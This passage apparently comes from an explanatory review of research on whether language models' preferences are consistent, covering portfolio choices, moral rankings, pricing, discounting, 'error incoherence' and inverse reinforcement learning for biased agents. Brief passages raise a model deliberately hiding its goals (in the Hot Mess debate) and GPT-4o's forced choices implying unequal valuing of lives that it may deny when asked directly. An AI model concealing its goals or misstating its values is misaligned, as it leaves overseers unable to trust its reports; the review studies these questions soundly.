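Buchanan and Foster obtained much better results for transitivity. They asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return is likely to vary. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They answered with a single letter and without reasoning.

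All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, which is the easiest case. Eleven scored between 0.957 and 1.000 for transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

All the models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices with the formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. They estimated β at about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. With these values, a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation scores higher than one with a 6% expected return and a 15% standard deviation for Qwen (6.9 against 5.2), but lower for Ministral (−1.4 against 3.0). Someone who asks for advice without saying how much risk she wants could therefore get a different portfolio depending on which model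 she asks, and even if each model is consistent, its choice may not match her preferences.

The models were much worse at ignoring irrelevant details. When both options were the same portfolio, a model without a position bias would have chosen each letter half the time. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average split of about 58 to 42, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because either letter leads to the same portfolio. But the bias could also determine which of two similar portfolios a model chooses.

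They also added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. Under the logit model, this shouldn't change the odds between the original two. Scores on this test, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds, for example from a 60% preference for one of the original portfolios over the other to an 82% preference.

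In Sen's example of the tea and the cocaine, the guest learned something about his host from the added option. The model learns nothing about the other two portfolios from a bad one, so its shift can't be defended that way. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, part of the shift could be chance, because Buchanan and Foster had to estimate those odds by counting repeated answers. They read Gemma 4's scores directly, so this doesn't apply to it.

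A developer can also change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B further towards one of two targets, a β of 0.0001 (almost no aversion to risk) or 0.0045. On new portfolios, the estimated values of β were 0.00009 and 0.0046. The training also nearly eliminated the position bias between identical portfolios. But in the more cautious version, the score for ignoring a bad third option fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and transitivity fell from 0.994 to 0.958.

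### Why the moral and financial results differ

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they score transitivity. Buchanan and Foster score each group of three options separately, while Wasson and colleagues count a whole set as a failure if it contains a single cycle. If each group of three independently had a 2% chance of forming a cycle, about half of all sets of 35 groups would contain at least one cycle.

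The percentages for individual groups aren't quite comparable either. Buchanan and Foster counted a group only if the model's first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so that the third choice could complete a cycle. If we score the moral choices this way, picking the middle option at random, they get about 95%, only slightly below most of the portfolio scores.

Buchanan and Foster also averaged results across the two orders before looking for cycles, the kind of averaging Wasson and colleagues warn about. Buchanan and Foster's transitivity scores therefore describe the models after a correction for position, but users get the models without that correction.

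The subject matter probably affects consistency too. Each portfolio comes with two numbers, and a simple formula accounts for most of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. But cruelty to animals and disloyalty to one's country have no obvious common scale. A model may weigh different features of a wrong depending on which other wrong it is compared with, as Tversky expected people to do with his five bets.

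### One ranking or several?

Researchers usually treat a model's cycles as noise around a single ranking, as in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which the next section covers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model instead draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. A model might have absorbed more than one point of view because millions of people with incompatible values wrote its training text, and many others gave the feedback used in later training.

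Seven open-weight models compared items in four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway self-driving car should hit, which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The models compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four different wordings, and the options were labeled with random letters. Some of the models reasoned before they answered.

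The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than a single ranking with equal noise could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when Chawla and colleagues analyzed each combination of wording and order separately, so differences between prompts can't explain them. But the excess was mostly small. For each group of three items, they measured how far the choice between the first and last fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires. On average, this shortfall exceeded what noise would produce by anywhere from almost zero to nine percentage points.

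To see how consistent rankings can produce a cycle, suppose a model draws one of these three rankings each time it answers:

| Ranking, from first to last to be sacrificed | How often the model uses it |
|---|---|
| Athlete, executive, old woman | 40% |
| Executive, old woman, athlete | 35% |
| Old woman, athlete, executive | 25% |

The first and third rankings put the athlete before the executive, so the model sacrifices the athlete in 65% of choices between those two people. The first and second put the executive before the old woman, so it sacrifices the executive in 75% of those choices. The second and third put the old woman before the athlete, so it sacrifices the old woman in 60% of those choices. Each answer follows a consistent ranking, but the majority choices form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox of voting.

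A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200%. Here they add up to exactly 200%. If the model had made each choice 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, and no mixture could produce it.

Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five noisy rankings to each model's answers, allowing for some answers to be random. They then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

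For the moral dilemmas, a mixture of three rankings was also fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors doctors and executives over them, and the third accounts for the remaining 15%. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, and it resembled the most common human ranking (a correlation of 0.68). Describing the older Gemma 3 12B's answers took about two rankings, neither of which resembled the main human ones.

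This doesn't show that Gemma 4 is more consistent than a person, because the human data combine answers from many people. A fair comparison would require many answers from each person.

When a model has several rankings on a question of fact, they are more likely to reflect confusion than a variety of values. For example, Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its most common ranking and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors concern particular cities instead of being spread evenly.

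Mixtures may not explain most of the inconsistency. A model with one ranking could fail the strong test because some pairs, like the two laptops in the first section, are harder to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues rule out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every item.

The fitted mixtures also leave some of the violations unexplained. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one ranking, yet the choices still failed the strong test. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, which had some of the largest violations in the study. By contrast, the fit for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas used almost all of the five rankings allowed. In tests on artificial data, the method became unreliable with five rankings, so this result may only mean that no small number of rankings describes the model well.

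Finally, Chawla and colleagues based their mixtures on answers combined from all four wordings and both orders. If a model follows one ranking when an option comes first and another when it comes second, the combined answers will look like a mixture of values. When Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately, 47 of their 60 sets didn't fit any mixture. Their test is strict and they used different models, but the result suggests that some of the rankings Chawla and colleagues found may depend on how the question was asked.

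### Prices that don't match trades

Companies have begun to use language models to estimate what a customer would pay, based on a description of what she wants. This works only if the model's answers to different questions imply the same values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do for flights, apartments and hotels, using six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models judged the preferences of a user rather than their own. The user had said, for example, that she mainly wanted a low fare.

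In some questions, the researchers asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In others, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make her indifferent between them.

Suppose a model says that a user would pay up to $300 for an eight-hour flight and $380 for a five-hour one, and the fares are $250 and $350. The slower flight is then worth $50 more to her than its fare and the faster one $30 more, so the faster flight would have to be $20 cheaper to make her indifferent. If the model instead says that she would be indifferent if the faster flight were $15 more expensive, that answer implies she should take the faster flight, although the model's earlier answer implies she should take the slower one. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments reversed their preferences in a similar way.

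Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times and looked for the values that best fitted all the average answers. The table shows the typical error that remained, as a percentage of the listed prices. It also shows how often the two kinds of question gave reliably different answers, and how often they reliably favoured opposite options, out of 48 comparisons per model:

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Different answers | Opposite choices |
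|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2% |

For flights and apartments, the errors are small enough that many users wouldn't notice them. The hotel errors are larger, but they aren't directly comparable. The researchers could adjust 19 values, one for each item, to fit each user's 38 answers about flights, but only three values to fit 23 answers about hotels.

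A count of reliable differences can mislead. Qwen had the fewest, but its errors for flights and apartments were about as large as the other models'. Its answers probably varied so much between attempts that the test often couldn't distinguish a contradiction from chance.

The test also assumes that each extra dollar of price makes an offer exactly one dollar less attractive. This is reasonable when fares differ slightly, but less so when someone on a tight budget is considering a $1,000 hotel room. Some of the disagreement about hotels may therefore come from this assumption rather than from the models. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so we don't know whether a person would do better.

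Breaking a comparison into smaller steps didn't help. A model's estimate of what a user would pay to save three hours should equal the sum of its estimates for each part of those three hours. In a separate test with four such comparisons, GPT-OSS 120B's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with 16 steps.

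## Do models become more consistent as they become more capable?

Four studies compare weaker models with stronger ones, or the same models with and without written reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. In one, larger models' choices fit a single ranking better, while in another, larger models make more of the choices that economists consider irrational in people. Most of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things as consistency.

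### One ranking for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models to choose between outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some, mostly pairs that seemed close in value. They usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

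They then fitted a random utility model to each language model's answers. Each outcome x has a utility that varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak a mean utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model chooses the horse Φ(1) = 84% of the time. If the kayak's variance were 3.5, the figure would be Φ(0.5) = 69%. The means give a single ranking of all the outcomes. If the fitted utilities also predict choices that weren't used to fit them, the model is following something close to that ranking.

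The predictions became steadily more accurate as models' scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here to measure capability. In the largest models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory when they compared gambles.

Coherence arguments predict a trend in this direction, but part of it may come from less noise rather than better-ordered preferences. The agent in the first section whose options had values of 2, 1 and 0 produces a cycle about 13% of the time if it chooses once from each pair. Doubling the gaps between the values lowers the figure to about 3% without changing the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models do choose more decisively.

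Averaging over both orders also hides some contradictions. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o answers "A" to express indifference when it isn't allowed to declare a tie. They also show that the fitted utilities predict choices better when the two orders are averaged.

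But a bias towards the first option would have the same effect whenever the model's preference was too weak to overcome it. In the last section's example of bonds and shares, the model would choose bonds 73% of the time without a position bias, but with the bias, the average over the two orders is 55%, which looks almost like indifference. Wasson and colleagues analysed the two orders separately and found that the order usually changed a model's ranking of moral wrongs.

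Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but indifference satisfies completeness too. A better test would be to raise the $3,000 slightly and see whether GPT-4o then chose the money in both orders. If it didn't, it might have a preferential gap, like the woman with the egg and the album.

The fitted ranking predicts a model's answers less well when the form of the question changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. GPT-4o's forced choices also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A model can therefore have very few preference cycles and still violate procedure invariance.

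### Money now or money later

More capable models look less consistent when they choose between money now and money later. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 now, and they excluded models whose answers didn't give a consistent curve. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve fitted their answers better and an exponential curve fitted them worse.

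Suppose a model treats $2,000 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. If it discounts exponentially, the equivalent sum doubles every year and reaches $32,000 after five years. If it discounts hyperbolically, the sum reaches only $6,000. Mazeika and colleagues stress that a hyperbolic discounter gives considerable weight to the distant future. But it may also abandon its plans, like the people in the earlier section on delayed rewards.

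The experiment didn't test for such reversals because every question offered the $1,000 immediately. Kirby and Herrnstein's test on people, by contrast, varied both delays. Still, the result shows that a model's choices can fit a single ranking on a given day even if that ranking would change as the dates approached.

### More accurate beliefs, more human preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025; latest draft January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024 on 16 questions from well-known experiments on people. The models were a large one, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered every question 100 times.

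Ten questions tested beliefs, including the card puzzle from an earlier section and the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. The other six tested preferences. In one of these, someone who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In a second version, she has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both versions leave her with either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

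The table shows how many questions each large model answered mostly rationally or mostly as people do. Some answers were neither.

| Model | Preferences: mostly rational (of 6) | Preferences: mostly human-like (of 6) | Beliefs: mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

These four models were 41 percentage points more likely than older models to answer a belief question rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally. They were 24 points more likely than smaller models of the same generation to answer a belief question rationally, but 33 points less likely to answer a preference question rationally.

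All four models gave the typical human answer every time they were asked a question about ambiguity, or unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and they also prefer the first urn when betting on black. These preferences are inconsistent because they imply that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the second urn, when the two chances must add up to 100%.

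The evidence on preferences is thin because it comes from only six questions. Asking a model the same question 100 times adds little, since most of the large models' results were 0% or 100%. "Rational" is also a narrower category than "consistent". A model that gambled in both versions of the $1,500 question would be consistent, but Bini and colleagues count a model as rational only if it chooses the certain option in both. They also treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although by their own figures it scores higher on MMLU (88.7 against 86.5), so a smaller model isn't always less capable.

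Another test of beliefs asked models to forecast a random series from a chart. Each value in the series keeps, on average, a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the mean. If the share is 20% and the last value was 50 above the mean, the best forecast is 10 above it. People expect high values to last longer than they do, and so did the smaller models, but three large models made forecasts close to what the true share implies. The large models made the same mistake as people when they forecast five steps ahead, or when the prompt explained how the series worked.

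Bini and colleagues found that telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by only about four percentage points on preferences and three on beliefs. They then added to this prompt on three questions about risk. Step-by-step instructions for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference. A summary of the mistakes people make, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the simple instruction.

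### What reasoning changes

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' decisions satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Models from several families, large and small, did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Tak and colleagues studied preferences in more detail mainly in one small model, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. With reasoning switched on, it chose almost exactly by expected value. A model that follows this rule would choose a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average, over a guaranteed $5. Qwen3-4B also weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

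Choosing by expected value is only one of many consistent ways to handle risk. If the cautious saver in the first section sought advice from a model that chooses by expected value, the advice might be to take the bet she had consistently refused.

Some of Qwen3-4B's other choices were harder to defend. It strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, even when nothing in the question suggested that the unknown odds were worse. It also seemed to require less money for longer waits than for shorter ones. The larger Qwen3-8B required more money for longer waits, as one would expect, but discounted little over short periods.

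Qwen3-4B also named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. A trader could buy a mug from such a model for $8, sell it back for $10, and make $2 each time. People usually do the opposite and ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. That can make them miss good trades, but a trader can't profit by buying from them and selling back.

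Tak and colleagues then induced emotions in the model, either by telling it to feel one or by changing its internal activity in a direction associated with one. Both methods modestly reduced Qwen3-4B's compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more. When they told the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. It sometimes accepted gambles worth less on average than the certain sum when they told it to feel anger. Fear induced by changing its internal activity had a smaller effect, and the model still gambled more often when the odds improved.

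Models reproduced the effects of emotion on people more faithfully with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, the induced emotion changed mainly the style of their answers in many tasks. A model that reasons can treat "I am afraid" as a premise and work out what a frightened person would do. Its answer then follows from the prompt, but changes when the prompt changes.

### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

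Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. Then

error = bias² + variance, and incoherence = variance / error.

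Suppose three models each add up a restaurant bill four times, and the right total is $100:

| Model | Answers ($) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 99, 103, 99, 103 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Incoherence depends on the kind of errors a model makes, not on their size. Model C therefore has an incoherence of 80% and model A has zero, even though C's error is a twentieth of A's. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a similar formula based on the probabilities of the answers.

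Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually running each task at least 30 times. In all three areas, errors were more incoherent on tasks that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could have caused this. They therefore divided the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

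Long reasoning may not be the cause of this variation, because a model that makes a mistake while reasoning may both write more and reach an unusual answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, the models' errors became slightly less incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed about the same or increased, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a goal. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the models improved more at aiming for the right goal than at reaching it reliably.

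Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. A critic objects in the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper doesn't measure incoherence in the ordinary sense. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong, while a rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, is perfectly coherent. The critic also says the paper assumes that models don't deliberately hide their goals.

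A commenter on the post compared the term to the old bad habit in AI research of giving a technical quantity an everyday name and then assuming the two are alike. Another commenter, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that some of the writing overstates what the results imply for superintelligent systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the more exact term "error incoherence" in its abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

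Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that simple definitions and measurements of how errors change with scale are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments are. He also said that we would be in a much better position if we had the critic's model with a tiny bias.

His reply is reasonable for tasks with a known right answer, where it helps to know whether a second attempt is likely to go differently. But Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that using such tasks limits what they can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* accepts their observations but argues that the conclusion for governance doesn't follow. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

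Incoherence in this sense is closer to a lack of repeatability than to inconsistent preferences. The drinks machine in the first section has no variance because its choices never changed, even though they formed a cycle. The measure therefore doesn't contradict the finding that larger models have fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged repeated answers before fitting their utilities, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured.

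### Why do the trends differ?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so a better model may imitate people's preferences more accurately. This would explain why larger models discount hyperbolically and avoid unknown odds. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another. Imitation could explain this too, because developers train these models on overlapping text.

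Imitation seems a poor explanation for the improvement in beliefs, because people also write down their mistakes. The models may still have learned the right answers to the famous belief puzzles from textbooks that explain them. But this can't account for all of the improvement, because the large models also made better short-term forecasts than the small ones on newly generated series.

Bini and colleagues suggest that feedback from people also makes preferences more human-like. When a question has no right answer, people may reward the answer they would give. Bini and colleagues haven't tested this, and all 12 of their models had some training on human feedback, so the explanation works only if newer models had more of it or a different kind. Feedback can also push a model away from human behaviour. Tak and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B named low selling prices because training it to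 be helpful made it avoid prices that favoured itself.

Explicit calculation best explains the difference between Bini's results and Tak's. Bini and colleagues' answer format put the choice first and a short explanation after it, so a model had to choose before it could write out a calculation. The reasoning models in Tak's study could first multiply each prize by its probability. Calculation helps most when the question supplies the numbers, which may be why these models still preferred known odds.

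If this is right, the trend towards human-like preferences may not continue in newer models that reason before they answer. Bini's comparison of model generations ends in 2024. Ford and colleagues' price tests, described in the last section, included models from 2026. Most of the newer models made smaller errors than the older Llama 3.3 70B, but Qwen 3.6 27B made larger ones on hotels.

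## Can a machine work out what an inconsistent person wants?

A person whose choices conflict may still have a goal, and a machine built to help her would have to infer it from what she does. Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for each thing the program might do, and the program learns to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward from it.

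To do this, it needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their choices. If it assumed that people always choose the best option, a single slip would contradict everything it had learned. Most methods therefore assume that people choose better options more often, according to the Boltzmann formula:

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b)).

V(a) is the total reward that option a leads to, and the sum runs over all the options b. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the logit model from the first section.

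Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73% of mornings and the bus on 27%. The ratio is about 2.7, or e¹, so β times the difference in value must be 1. The train is then worth one unit more to her than the bus if β is 1, and half a unit more if β is 2. This ambiguity is harmless because the unit is arbitrary and she values the train more either way.

In this model, all mistakes are random. Suppose a woman wants to stop eating pastries, but her route to work passes a bakery and she gives in on 73% of mornings. The same calculation implies that a pastry is worth more to her than going without. Watching her for longer makes the machine more confident of the wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the similar example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour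 well and still be wrong about what they value.

### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues tried to solve this problem by including the bias in the model. Their simulated people walk around a grid of streets and choose between a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives utility both on arrival and one step later, so a nearby donut shop can be tempting even if the cafe is better overall.

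The walkers discount hyperbolically. Alice is naive about this, so she takes the shortest route to the cafe and stops at a donut shop on the way. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation.

For example, suppose a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A donut gives 10 units on arrival, and the cafe gives 36 units one step after arrival. The nearer donut shop is two steps from the start. The cafe is five steps away by the short route and seven by the long one.

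| Position and route | Value of a donut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, short route to the cafe | 10/3 = 3.3 | 36/7 = 5.1 |
| At the start, long route to the cafe | 10/3 = 3.3 | 36/9 = 4.0 |
| At the door of the second donut shop, two steps from the cafe | 10 | 36/4 = 9.0 |

If Alice had simply wanted a donut, she would have gone to the nearer shop, and if she weren't subject to temptation, she would have walked on to the cafe. If her choices contain no noise, her route fits this example only if the cafe is worth between about 23 and 40 units. Beth's detour makes sense only if the cafe is worth between 30 and 40, because above 40 she could trust herself to walk past the donuts.

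The program isn't told whether the person is like Alice or like Beth. It considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner, calculates how likely each one makes the observed route, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, so it infers the person's preferences and biases together. The result can remain uncertain. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have made her detour because she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

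In another test, the program analyzed three walks by one person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the cafe. It gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice rated explanations of a third walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In a second experiment, people who had not seen the earlier choices wrote their own explanations. The three most plausible kinds of explanation for each route were the same for the program as for these people. For both the program and the people, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency.

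The evidence from the three walks is weaker. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Also, agreement with human judges shows only that the program interprets behaviour as people do. Evans and colleagues said that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

### One behaviour, two opposite goals

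Evans and colleagues decided which biases their program could consider. A more ambitious approach would have the machine work out for itself both what people want and how they go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that a machine can't do this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a planner applied to a reward. The reward R represents what she wants. The planner p represents all her reasoning, including her biases, and turns the reward into a policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the machine already knows π perfectly. The machine then has to find the right p and R among all the pairs for which p(R) = π.

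For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which reverses the sign of the reward it receives and then does whatever p would do. In symbols, −p(R) = p(−R). If we give this opposite planner the opposite reward, the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

For example, a man who takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast may dislike getting wet and plan well, or he may love getting wet and always pick the plan that is worst for him. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, including ones nobody has observed, so further observation can't distinguish them. The argument applies to any planner, however biased.

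Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because any reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores that reward and just does what the person does. This matters if the machine acts for the person. The machine's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done for the person's true reward. Whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

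### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out a man who loves rain and always plans backwards, though he seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The rain-lover's program needs only two more minus signs than the ordinary man's, and in some programming languages it could be shorter.

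Other simple explanations are useless in different ways:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

The second row uses the same trick that made the twitching creature in an earlier section a perfect maximiser. Every correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour. These three contain almost nothing else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

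Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than these. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. It would also have to specify which influences count as biases, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people which of the Allais choices were rational and got different answers.

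This part of the argument is less convincing. The true explanation could be very long and still be the shortest one that produces such complicated behaviour. Physicists could also fit their data with a bare list of everything that happens, yet simplicity still seems to help them find laws. But even if the true explanation is the shortest, the same explanation with its signs reversed is almost as short, so simplicity gives little reason to reject the reversed version.

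The machine needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption that observation can't establish about what people value or what counts as a mistake. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example that people are at least weakly rational. This rules out the rain-lover, who always does the worst thing for himself. It doesn't rule out the second row of the table, where the planner is perfectly rational, so the machine would need further assumptions about what people are likely to want.

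People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and where he is being irrational. Behaviour alone can't settle these questions, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching each other.

Examining a person's reasoning might also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but either would explain her call. A machine that could read her reasoning could tell them apart, but only if it knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for.

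### The unused gym membership

Even a machine that knows how a person plans may be unable to find out what she wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining gives her a reward of -1, exercising at the next step gives -16, and the benefits at the step after that give 30. At either of the first two steps, she can instead go home for a reward of 0.

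If she weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her at the start. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. If she is naive, she joins but doesn't exercise. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't join. If she is resolute, as McClennen recommended, she joins and exercises.

Now compare the naive member with another naive woman, who enjoys having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it:

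| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining over going home, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising over going home, once she has joined | −1 | −1 |
| Total if she joins and exercises, without discounting | 13 | 0 |
| Total if she joins and goes home, without discounting | −1 | 1 |

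Under the Boltzmann formula, only the differences between the options' values affect the choice, so the two women join the gym equally often and skip it equally often. Even a machine that had been given the fact that both are naive, and exactly how they discount, could never tell them apart by watching these choices. Yet without discounting, the first woman's best plan is to exercise, and the second's is to keep her membership and stay at home.

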